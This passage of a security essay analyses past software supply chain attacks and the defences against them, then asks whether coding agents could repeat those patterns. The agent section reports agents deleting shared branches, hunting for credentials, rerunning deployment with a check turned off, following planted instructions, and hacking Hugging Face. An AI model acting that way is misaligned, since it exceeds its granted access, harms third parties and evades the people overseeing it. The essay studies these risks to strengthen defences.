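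The table shows what each check would probably have found if somebody had run it in time.

| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Codecov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify build provenance | Would pass | Would fail if it had to cover the release archive | Would fail |
| Rebuild on a clean machine | Would differ | Would match if built from the archive in the same way | Not needed, because the script is its own source |
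| Compare the released source with the repository | No source released | Would show the extra line | Would show the changed line |
| Test the compiler with a second one | Would find nothing | Would find nothing | Would find nothing |

In the SolarWinds case, a clean machine would have compiled only the genuine source, and the result would not have contained the back door. Repeating the build on the same server would not have helped, because the malicious program would have swapped the file again. Outsiders couldn't have done the rebuild, since Orion's source is not public. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to alter all three in the same way. Rebuilding agent-written code on a machine that the agent cannot change relies on the same principle.

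Provenance would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because a signed statement is only as reliable as the system that makes it, and the attackers controlled the build server. The server would have listed the right repository and instructions, and its signature would have been valid.

Provenance would have worked well against the Codecov attack, because the attacker uploaded the altered script directly, bypassing the company's release process. But a simple checksum was enough to expose the change, and apparently only one customer out of thousands compared it. Better evidence would have made little difference unless the build servers had checked it automatically and refused to run a script that failed the check.

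XZ Utils is the hardest of the three cases. Someone who rebuilt a distribution's package from the release archive with the same tools would have reproduced the back door, and the checksums would have matched. A less careful rebuild could have revealed more, because building outside the packaging process or with a different compiler would have produced a library without the back door and with different checksums. But the checksums would probably have differed for innocent reasons too, and the person doing the rebuild could easily have blamed the change of tools.

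Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra line, but among a long list of legitimate differences. Release archives for projects like this one normally contain build files that aren't in the repository. To get a useful result, a reviewer would have had to regenerate those files or compare them with their original sources. The altered file was a copy of a standard one, and Freund found that the original did not contain the line.

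Distributions could also have insisted on archives that a build service had generated from the repository, with provenance to prove it. The extra line would then have had to be in the repository, where more people might have seen it. But Jia Tan was allowed to add files there, and the two test files had been there for five weeks without anyone objecting.

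## Harmful code inside dependencies

XZ Utils was a dependency of the Linux distributions that adopted it. Their own code was clean, but the back door came with a library they had good reason to trust. In many other attacks, the harmful code also comes from a dependency, and the attacker never changes the project's source or build server.

Installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to an earlier finding cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026).

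Harmful code enters the dependency tree in two main ways: a trusted package changes owners or is hijacked, or the package manager resolves a familiar name to the wrong source. In both cases, the code may stay inactive on most machines, which has a large effect on how long it survives.

### event-stream, 2018

event-stream is a JavaScript toolkit for handling data that arrives piece by piece. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, but its author, Dominic Tarr, had not released a new version for two years. It was one of 422 packages he owned on npm. When a user called right9ctrl offered to help that summer, Tarr handed over full publishing rights.

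According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), the new maintainer, right9ctrl, made some harmless changes and then, on 9 September, released version 3.3.6 with a small new dependency, `flatmap-stream`, which was still harmless. A week later, right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0. The malicious code first appeared on 5 October, in a new version of `flatmap-stream`.

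This order worked because of how npm resolves version ranges. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) explains that many projects specified event-stream `^3.3.5`, which accepts any later version below 4.0.0, so they moved to 3.3.6 automatically. That version depended on a range of `flatmap-stream` versions that included the malicious one. But anyone who looked at the newest event-stream, 4.0.0, would not have found the dependency.

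The target was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, most of the malicious code was encrypted in a file disguised as test data. The decryption key was the description of the project using the package, and only Copay's description worked. Even then, the code acted only during a release build, when it altered another library so that the finished app could steal from its users. The app took private keys only from accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

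Copay's developers were unlikely to see this in their own repository. Like the program on SolarWinds' build server, the malicious code put the original file back afterwards. Copay first said that none of its public releases contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. A second build on a clean machine would not have revealed the tampering, because the same dependencies would have altered the app in the same way.

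A deprecation warning, which tells developers to stop using an outdated function, exposed the attack. On 29 October the developer Jayden Seric reported that nodemon, a development tool that depended on event-stream, was unexpectedly printing such a warning. The malicious code used an outdated function for decryption, and it called that function even on machines that had nothing to do with Copay, because it had to try the key to find out whether it worked.

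Nobody could explain the warning for three weeks. On 20 November another user suspected an injection attack and raised it with the event-stream project. npm removed `flatmap-stream` on 26 November, the day its security team says it was notified. By then the malicious code had about 8 million downloads. Snyk thinks the code would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

### A familiar name from the wrong source

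Companies often keep internal packages in a private registry and get everything else from a public one. If the package manager searches both, an outsider who learns the name of an internal package can publish a package with the same name on the public registry, and the package manager may install that one instead. This attack is called dependency confusion. Unlike attacks that use misspelt names, it can't be caught by checking the spelling, because the name is correct.

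The researcher Alex Birsan made the technique famous in 2021. According to Bagmar and Saraf, he got into the systems of companies including Apple and Microsoft by publishing public packages with the same names as private ones. Birsan disclosed the weakness himself, so the case doesn't show how quickly the companies would have noticed a hostile package. npm and other package managers have since changed to prioritise private packages, according to The Hacker News' *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023).

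That did not protect users of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds, which at the time relied on a package called `torchtriton` from PyTorch's own registry. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* quotes PyTorch's explanation that PyPI took precedence, so Python's installer, pip, installed the malicious package instead of PyTorch's.

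PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. Cyware reported more than 2,300 downloads of the malicious package within a week. The download count is an upper limit on the harm and probably overstates it, because, according to SecurityWeek, the malicious program ran only when someone imported the Triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. When the program ran, it uploaded the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from their home directory.

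The program sent the files out through encrypted DNS queries, according to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). The uploader denied any malicious intent and said the collected data was gone. PyTorch learned of the package at 4:40 p.m. GMT on 30 December, according to Vumetric's *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023). The public accounts don't seem to identify what alerted PyTorch.

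### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, 2026

Cursor, a code editor based on VS Code, has a built-in coding agent and its own marketplace for extensions. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* says this affected at most 5,000 users.

Some of them may have received the malware without doing anything that day, since editors often update extensions in the background. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that automatic updates could have installed it.

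OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that only one file differed from the normal extension. The attackers had added 66 lines at the top, which ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The extension had no install scripts, so blocking them would not have stopped the attack. The added code put the attackers' key on the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, tried to open a connection for them to use, and made sure it would start again after a reboot. It also suppressed nearly all its own errors, and the extension kept working.

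Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attackers placed their copies directly on the marketplace's download cache, under the extension's real ID. Codecov's attacker had similarly replaced a finished file at the point of distribution. Anthropic's release process and Open VSX, a public extension registry, were suspected first, but neither was the source.

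The attackers' route to that cache began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company it used for training and running models. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key opened a store of old agent traces, detailed records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. Some traces still contained users' credentials, which the attackers used to get further in. These records make coding agents easier to monitor, but they can also contain every secret the agents came across.

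Hall (2026) writes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the security company Phorion detected the back door. Phorion sells software that watches for suspicious behaviour on Macs, so it most likely caught the extension doing something on a monitored machine that an editor add-on has no reason to do, such as adding a login key. OpenSourceMalware also thanks Dean Hardcastle, who alerted it after seeing the attack in real time.

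### Quiet on most machines

If a developer had installed the malicious `flatmap-stream` in an empty project, run it and recorded every file and connection, the record would have shown no theft, no matter how often they repeated the test. The condition that triggered the malicious code in `torchtriton` was much simpler, but a test that stopped after installation would have missed that theft too.

Conditions can also arise by accident. In the Cursor case, mistakes in the malicious code would normally prevent it from turning on remote login unless someone had started the editor with administrator rights. An analyst who tested the extension as an administrator could therefore have seen it turn on remote login, even though it failed to do so on most victims' machines.

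One weakness of conditional code is that it has to check its condition on every machine it runs on, even those where it will do nothing else. The event-stream attack was discovered because this check happened to use an outdated function. Defenders can't count on that, because a typical check reads a single setting, as plenty of ordinary software does.

Reading code can sometimes reveal an attack that running it does not. After people obtained the encrypted part of `flatmap-stream`, a GitHub user called maths22 tried the descriptions of npm packages as keys until Copay's worked. This revealed the target and then the rest of the code. But someone first had to decide that a tiny helper package was worth examining.

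### Pinning and lockfiles

A project pins a dependency when it asks for one exact version instead of a range. Pinning only `event-stream` to version 3.3.6 would not have been enough, because that version accepted a range of `flatmap-stream` versions. A lockfile solves this by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. A project that kept installing from a lockfile made before 5 October 2018 would never have received the malicious code.

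Pinning protects a project only until the next update. If a developer had created the lockfile a few days later, it would have pinned the malicious version, and colleagues would have kept installing it. Pinning also delays security fixes. It is a poor fit for PyTorch's nightly users, who want the newest build.

What the project pins also matters. npm's lockfile records a checksum for each package as well as its version number, so a swapped file will fail the check. *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026) advises allowing only specific versions of important editor extensions. This would have protected Cursor users who had approved an older, untouched version, but not necessarily those who had approved 2.1.312 or 2.1.313, the version numbers on the altered copies. A rule that checks only the ID and version number cannot tell an altered copy from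 a genuine one.

Heaton also points out that an ordinary list of approved extensions would have failed here, because any list that allowed Claude Code would also have allowed the attackers' copy.

### Scanning packages

Package scanners come in two basic kinds. A static scanner reads the files without running them and looks for suspicious features, such as hidden text, unexpected network addresses or code that decrypts something and then executes it. A dynamic scanner runs the package on an isolated machine and records which files, programs and connections it uses. Many services use both.

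The event-stream attackers used conditional behaviour, which mainly defeats dynamic scanning, and encryption, which mainly defeats static scanning. Arvanitis and colleagues conclude that conventional program analysis would probably have missed the attack. They also note that several of the hidden strings, once decoded, would have looked suspicious in such a small utility. The malicious code was in the package's minified file, a compressed version that a tool normally generates from readable source. Regenerating that file from the source and comparing it with the published one would probably have exposed the added code, even if nobody understood what it did.

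More recent attackers have used encryption in a similar way. On 30 January 2026, someone with stolen publishing credentials released malicious updates to four extensions on Open VSX. Hive Pro's *Attackers Hijack Open VSX Extensions to Spread GlassWorm Malware* reports that the extensions had over 22,000 downloads and more than two years of normal use, so checks for new accounts or imitated names would not have flagged them. The main malicious code stayed encrypted until it ran, but the small program that decrypted it was readable and nearly identical in all four extensions, so a static scanner could match it.

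The Cursor extension would have been easier to catch because it had no elaborate condition. A dynamic scanner that loaded it on an isolated machine should have detected the change to the list of login keys within moments. However, a scanner has to load a package, not just install it, and for one like `indexed-btree` it also has to call the function that contains the malicious code.

A high detection rate is not enough to make a scanner useful, because almost every release is harmless. Let *p* be the share of releases that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless releases that it flags by mistake. The share of its alarms that are real is then

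*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a hypothetical registry receives 20,000 new releases a day, 20 of them malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 18 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, about half the alarms are real. Cutting false alarms tenfold helps reviewers far more than catching the two malicious releases the scanner misses.

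Post-mortems rarely help us estimate *f*, because they record that a scanner or researcher caught a particular package, but not how many harmless packages the same method flagged that week. We can get a rough idea for one simple rule, which is to flag every Python project that uses an option to make pip search an additional registry. Dependency confusion in Python often relies on this option. Bagmar and Saraf found it in about 6,900 files that list Python projects' dependencies, and in another 5,500 README files. The address of one PyTorch registry appears in over 10,000 dependency files. These are rough counts from GitHub's search, but they suggest that a warning about every extra registry would mostly interrupt people doing something legitimate. It would work better to list the registries a project is supposed to use and flag any others.

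### Cooldowns

A cooldown relies on someone else to catch a malicious release before the wait, of say a day or a week, is over.

Ten of the attacks described so far involved a malicious release of a package or extension and have at least an approximate discovery date. People identified six of them within about a day: Nx, the first Shai-Hulud worm, axios, TanStack, ChainDrop and the Cursor extension. `torchtriton` went undetected for five days, XZ Utils for about five weeks, event-stream for more than six weeks, and `indexed-btree` for up to three months. A one-day cooldown would have protected users from roughly six of the ten, and a one-week cooldown from seven.

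These ten well-known cases are not a random sample, and the count leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. The differences between the quick and slow discoveries are more informative than the total. The six quick discoveries involved popular software or malware that spread conspicuously, often both. In the three slowest cases, the code stayed inactive in most of the places it reached. Cooldowns work well against attackers who want many victims quickly, but poorly against those who are after one target and can wait.

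A common objection to waiting before installing a package is that someone has to install it before anyone can notice the harm, so if everybody waited a week, they would notice it a week later.

This is true of attacks that come to light only through a victim's symptoms. The event-stream attack was discovered because a warning puzzled a developer, and the XZ Utils attack because Freund noticed slow logins. But both had already outlasted any cooldown that most projects would accept, so waiting would have reduced protection very little, although it might have delayed the discovery. Security companies can scan a release the moment it appears, whether or not anyone else installs it. A researcher at one such company raised the quick alarm over TanStack.

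In the Cursor case, it is unclear whether someone had to run the extension before the attack was detected. If Phorion's alert came from a customer's machine, someone did, and a universal cooldown would have removed that early warning unless scanners or test machines provided it instead. In practice, cooldowns are far from universal. Cursor's cooldown for extensions is off by default, so many people will keep installing new versions immediately, and those who wait will benefit partly because others are exposed to attacks first.

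Heaton argues that any cooldown longer than about 12 hours would have kept the altered extension off every machine. Heaton made this argument before Cursor explained that the attackers had put their copies directly on the cache. The argument holds if the cooldown started when the altered files appeared. If it started when a genuine version with the same version number was released, an altered copy might already have looked old enough to install.

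The waiting period also has to run separately for every version of every package in the dependency tree. As with axios, the attackers behind event-stream published a clean version of their dependency first, and `flatmap-stream` was two months old when it turned malicious. A one-week wait based on the package's age would have let the malicious version through immediately, while one based on the version's age would only have postponed the infection from 5 to 12 October.

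Waiting to install a new version leaves a project exposed if that version fixes a vulnerability attackers are already using. Projects therefore need a way to let urgent fixes through, but a person or an independent advisory should confirm that the fix is real, since attackers can also label a malicious release urgent. Attackers can also adapt by delaying their code's harmful behavior until after the usual cooldown. That would hide it from people who watch only what a release does in its first days, but a scanner that analyzes the code could still detect it.

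The table gives the time from the first availability of the malicious code to its discovery.

| Case | Form | Signal that exposed it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Package changed hands; conditional behaviour | Deprecation warning in another program | 24 days to the warning, 46 to the explanation |
| Dependency confusion, 2021 | Name resolved to the wrong source | The researcher disclosed it | Not applicable |
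| `torchtriton`, 2022 | Name resolved to the wrong source; ran only on import | Not public | About 5 days |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, 2026 | Trusted extension replaced in the marketplace | Probably security monitoring on a user's machine | At most 11 hours |

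## Which of these patterns coding agents could reproduce

The attackers described so far put harmful code into install scripts, build steps and dependencies. Coding agents edit the same kinds of files in their normal work, which suggests the following argument:

1. Coding agents have the access that these patterns required.
2. Much of what agents write enters projects with little human reading.
3. Agents have the skill to write such changes.
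4. Something would lead an agent to write one.
5. So we should expect coding agents to reproduce some of these patterns.

Access, light review and skill would show only that an agent could do this. The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, which has the least public evidence.

### Access

Coding agents often need permission to read and write the source repository, run shell commands, install packages and connect to the automated pipelines that test and release the software. Some also get access to cloud services and production systems. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements into six levels by what the agent may do without asking. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages while a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, it plans, writes, tests and submits a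 change alone, and a person reviews only the finished result. The same agent can work at either level, so we can't infer how much access it has from which product a company uses.

Several research teams have counted pull requests to find out whether agents actually change the files they can access. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that someone has to accept, or merge, before it enters the project. Most of the counts use AIDev, a large collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub.

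Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, looked at pipeline files, which tell a server what to run after each change. Of about 33,600 agent pull requests, 2,383, or 7%, changed at least one. Nearly all of these changes were to files for GitHub Actions, the service mentioned earlier. Projects merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.8% of the others. (The 3.25% in Ghaleb's abstract is the share of file changes that involved YAML, a general configuration format. Only a third of those were to pipeline files.)

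Pipeline files are one kind of deployment file. Others describe the containers a program runs in or the servers it needs. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) covers 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from AIDev and a second collection, MOSAIC-3M, that includes human work. In both collections, about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and deployment files together, compared with 3.3% of the human ones. Another 4% to 5% of the agents' pull requests changed deployment files but not application code. Altogether, roughly one in ten merged agent pull requests changed how the software was tested, packaged or deployed.

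*AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) provides the best evidence on build files in the narrower sense. It covers 387 agent pull requests, selected because they changed files for four common build tools, including Make, so it shows what these changes were like but not how often agents make them. Of the 945 build files, 824 had none of the quality problems that the study's scanner looks for, either before or after the agent's edit, and a manual check suggested that most of these edits were simple, such as a new version number. In 66 files, the agents introduced 364 problems. The most common was a wildcard in place of a dependency's version, which lets the build fetch whatever release is newest. The agents also wrote passwords or keys directly into build files five times. These problems look like ordinary careless programming, but a wildcard could also let a malicious release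 into the build.

Agents add new dependencies much less often. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests (1.3%) added a dependency to the project's manifest. Projects merged 57.4% of these, compared with 72.5% of the whole sample. The agents specified a version for three quarters of the new dependencies, which Twist and Zhang consider good practice. But their count includes version ranges, like the one that exposed event-stream's users.

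Twist and Zhang also found that most of the commonly added packages were for testing and development, a pattern they describe as conservative and security-conscious. That is true for people who use the finished program, which usually doesn't include testing tools. It is less reassuring for developers, because these tools run on their machines and build servers, where the npm worms found credentials to steal.

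The 1.3% figure may also be out of date. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may have avoided new dependencies partly because they struggled to install packages, and their data ends in November 2025. In more recent tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 declared the intended package in most runs. The test tasks were chosen because a package would help, so the two rates aren't comparable, but the results suggest that a current agent will add a dependency when it has a reason to.

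None of these studies counts changes to install scripts. Soualhi and Suleiman treat `package.json` as application configuration, Twist and Zhang read it only for its dependencies, and Ghammam and Almukhtar don't include npm. An agent that can add a dependency to `package.json` can also edit the scripts in the same file, but we don't know how often agents do this.

The first premise therefore holds for patterns that need only a change to a project's files, but not for every pattern. The SolarWinds attackers worked on the build server and didn't change the repository, and the npm worms needed publishing credentials. An agent with ordinary repository access has neither build server access nor publishing credentials, although some organisations give their agents much more access.

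### How much people read

Soualhi and Suleiman call a merge silent if nobody other than the author commented on the pull request or reviewed it. They matched pull requests containing both application code and deployment files to similar ones containing only application code. Among the matched agent pull requests that included deployment files, 43% in AIDev and 56% in MOSAIC-3M merged silently, compared with 19% of comparable human pull requests. Half of the agents' silent merges took about 30 minutes or less.

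One possible explanation is that trusted maintainers use agents on their own projects and approve the results themselves. Soualhi and Suleiman tested this by looking only at contributors without write access to the repository. Those working without agents got a review for 82.7% of their pull requests, compared with 63.6% for those using agents. The gap remained after they controlled for the size of the change and the popularity of the project.

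Deployment files didn't reliably lead to more review either. Including them made a review somewhat more likely in AIDev but less likely in MOSAIC-3M, where the difference is based on only 80 matched pairs and may be due to chance.

The share of merges that were silent is best treated as an upper limit on the share that went in unread. The person who started the agent may have read every line before opening the pull request, and a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without comment. The silent share also varies a great deal between products, and OpenAI's Codex accounted for 90% of all silent agent merges in AIDev.

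Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Ghammam and Almukhtar found that projects merged 61.4% of the pull requests with build changes, usually as soon as the automated checks passed and without reviewer edits. Some reviewers wrote only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Passing the checks is also weaker evidence when the change affects the checks themselves. Soualhi and Suleiman warn that unreviewed pipeline changes make this kind of verification circular.

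People also read little while the agent is working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Auto mode replaces many of those requests with an automated classifier, but the agent can edit files inside the project without this check because people can review the edits later through version control. That is reasonable if someone does review them.

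*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects accepted agent pull requests less often than human ones in the same repositories, but a rejection doesn't mean that someone read the code and objected to it. In one study the paper cites, most rejected agent pull requests were duplicates, failed their builds or tests, or lost the reviewer's attention. In another, faults in how the code worked were the main problem among rejected pull requests that had review comments, so some reviewers do look closely.

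*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared the descriptions of 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 human pull requests with the code they changed. The agents' descriptions matched the code at least as well as the human ones did, and the agents' changes usually touched fewer files. A reviewer who relies on the description will therefore usually get a fair idea of the change. However, the measure compares the overall meaning of the two texts, so it can't show whether the description accounts for any particular line.

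The second premise is true of a large minority of agent changes, and perhaps of most in some projects. Nearly all of the evidence comes from popular open-source repositories in 2025. Companies that require review may do better, and private projects with a single developer probably do worse.

### Skill

Most of the harmful changes in the earlier cases were not difficult to program. The Codecov attacker changed one line of a script, and the visible change to axios was little more than an added dependency. General evidence of agents' coding ability is therefore enough to judge whether they could write a working install script or build step.

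That evidence is strong. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python repositories. Projects merged 7,293 of the pull requests. The paper compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' work was no more likely to introduce bugs, and in some comparisons less likely. The agents did mostly repetitive, well-defined tasks, so this doesn't show that they matched people on the hardest work. But changing a build file is often repetitive and well defined too. In Ghaleb's data, automated runs succeeded about 75% of the time whether or not the agent had changed the pipeline.

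These figures describe agents from 2025, and current models can do considerably more. In June, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, although it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* also describes a test in which agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Agents completed versions that would take a person weeks.

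METR couldn't find an upper limit to what Mythos 5 could do because too few of its tasks were hard enough. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure.

The SolarWinds and XZ attacks depended on a different skill, acting without anyone noticing. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation of this argument that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. If evaluators can no longer find the limits of what a model can do openly, they will probably find it even harder to rule out covert capabilities.

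So the third premise is true of writing the change itself. Whether agents could match the more careful attackers is much less certain, and good results on programming tests don't show whether they could.

### Motive

Anthropic says an agent might do something dangerous because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows instructions that an outsider planted, or pursues a goal of its own. Honest mistakes cause harm by accident, so the other three reasons matter most here.

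An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user would allow. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared Git repository. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a production database. In two further examples adapted from the log, one agent ran into a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials, and another failed a pre-deployment check and tried again with the check turned off.

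These incidents show that an agent can do some of the things that attackers do, including searching for credentials, without a hostile purpose. Anthropic chose the adapted examples to illustrate what auto mode should block, and in each of them the action was visible in the agent's own tool call. They are therefore evidence that agents overstep their instructions, but not that they do so through an install script or a build step. Even if such indirect cases happened, we would expect few of them in this kind of log, because people can record only the incidents they notice.

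Planted instructions give an agent a motive from outside, even if it has no inclination to cause harm. In a related attack, attackers used malicious Nx packages to try to make victims' AI tools help search for sensitive data. Anthropic's defence is to scan what the agent reads and warn it about suspicious content, while a separate classifier judges the agent's actions without seeing that content. For this kind of motive, the fourth premise depends mostly on how well such defences work, and much less on the model's own inclinations.

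The third possibility, a goal of the agent's own, is the most disputed. Anthropic writes in the auto mode article, "We don't currently see this in practice." Anthropic wrote this when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more serious incidents have followed. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models that manipulated people online. The Hugging Face incident was a main subject of *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), which METR's president gave on 30 September.

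*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes these incidents as AI systems capably pursuing goals that their supervisors would not approve of. This description is broader than Anthropic's category. An agent can break into another company's systems because it has developed its own aim, or because breaking in looked like the quickest way to finish its assigned task. Only the first motive would contradict Anthropic's statement, but both would support the fourth premise, because either could lead an agent to cause serious harm that nobody asked for.

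Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. A model is misaligned, in this sense, if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want.

METR reviewed that estimate in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version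 also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's reasoning is less reassuring about build files than its verdict suggests. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe may still be able to add a harmful build step, which takes far less ability. And a risk that is low because models are limited will grow as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. Only a month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models were improving rapidly.

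### The evidence for each pattern

The table applies the argument to each of the three patterns. Its fourth column separates ordinary changes, which are common, from harm an agent causes deliberately to pursue its own goal. No public case of such deliberate harm is known for any of the three patterns.

| Pattern | Access needed | Do agents commonly have it? | Public evidence of agents acting there | Record that would show it |
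|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install scripts | Write access to the project's manifest; publishing rights to reach the package's users | Manifest: yes. Publishing: usually not | No count of ordinary edits. No known public case of deliberate harm | Changes to the manifest and the list of approved scripts; a log of the programs an install started |
| Build steps | Write access to build or pipeline files; access to the build server for an attack like the one on SolarWinds | Files: yes. Server: usually not | Pipeline changes in 7% of pull requests (Ghaleb); 387 pull requests with build changes (Ghammam and Almukhtar). No known public case of deliberate harm | Changes to the file; the build server's log; a comparison with a separate build |
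| Dependencies | Write access to the manifest; control of the package for an attack like the one on event-stream | Manifest: yes. Someone else's package: no | New dependencies in 1.3% of pull requests (Twist and Zhang). No known public case of deliberate harm | Changes to the manifest and lockfile; the registry's record of the package |

The empty cells in the fourth column could mean that agents don't do this, that they have done it and nobody noticed, or that a company noticed and kept it private. We can't tell which from the studies of pull requests, because they counted files, merges, reviews and common quality problems, and none of them looked for harmful intent.

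### Patient attackers and short tasks

One objection is that coding agents are nothing like the people behind the most serious attacks. Jia Tan spent about two years earning trust before releasing the XZ back door, and the SolarWinds attackers sent out harmless trial changes months before the real ones. Both had a target and a plan. An agent usually works on one task that someone else chose, then stops. If those attacks succeeded because of patience and planning, we may learn little about agents from past supply chain attacks.

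Much of the patience in these attacks went into getting access. Jia Tan first had to earn a maintainer's rights, whereas a coding agent starts with permission to change the repository. Other attackers moved quickly once they had access, and the one who compromised TanStack finished publishing within minutes. An overeager agent can cause harm without a plan, through the way it carries out an ordinary task.

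The objection is still right about concealment. The XZ and SolarWinds attackers worked hard to avoid attention, and there seems to be no public case of a coding agent doing anything similar for months. Rein writes that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

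For now, an overeager or misdirected agent that changes a build file nobody reads is a more realistic concern than one that imitates Jia Tan. It is also easier to deal with, because anyone can find the change in the project's history. Rein warns against relying on this for too long. Logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them, so Rein argues that companies should treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record its actions as carefully as any other critical security system.

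## Watching what a command does while it runs

Several of the earlier attacks left clues in a program's behavior, even though people who looked at the code had found nothing wrong. The Justice Department saw Orion contact an unfamiliar system, but SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw in the software. The XZ back door was public for five weeks before slow logins led Freund to it. In both cases somebody had to be curious about an odd symptom, whereas monitoring software can look for such symptoms on every run. In March 2025, it exposed an attack on the builds of thousands of projects.

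### An unexpected connection

tj-actions/changed-files is an add-on for GitHub Actions that works out which files a pull request has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's security advisory. Projects usually refer to an add-on like this by a movable version label. On 14 March an attacker moved all 361 of the add-on's labels to a single malicious commit, as Esler (2025) reported in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*. Any build that used one of the labels then ran the attacker's code, although nobody had edited the project's own files.

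The malicious code downloaded a second program, which collected secrets from the build job's memory and printed them in the build log. Anyone could read the log if the repository was public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private keys among the exposed secrets.

A reviewer would have had little reason to look closely at the commit. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the attacker disguised the commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies. The attacker then added it to a genuine pull request from the bot, which the repository merged automatically. The commit's title described it as routine lockfile maintenance.

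Harden-Runner, a StepSecurity program that records what build jobs do, detected the attack. The company's own account, Sharma's *Harden-Runner detection* (2025), says that an unexpected address appeared in a job's network traffic. Unit 42 also credits StepSecurity's researchers with the discovery. The address belonged to GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text, so a list of known malicious sites would probably not have included it. Harden-Runner flagged the address because it compares each job's connections with the same job's earlier ones.

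The download triggered the alarm. Sharma found no evidence that the program sent the secrets to any outside address, so a monitor that looked only for stolen data leaving the machine would probably have missed the attack.

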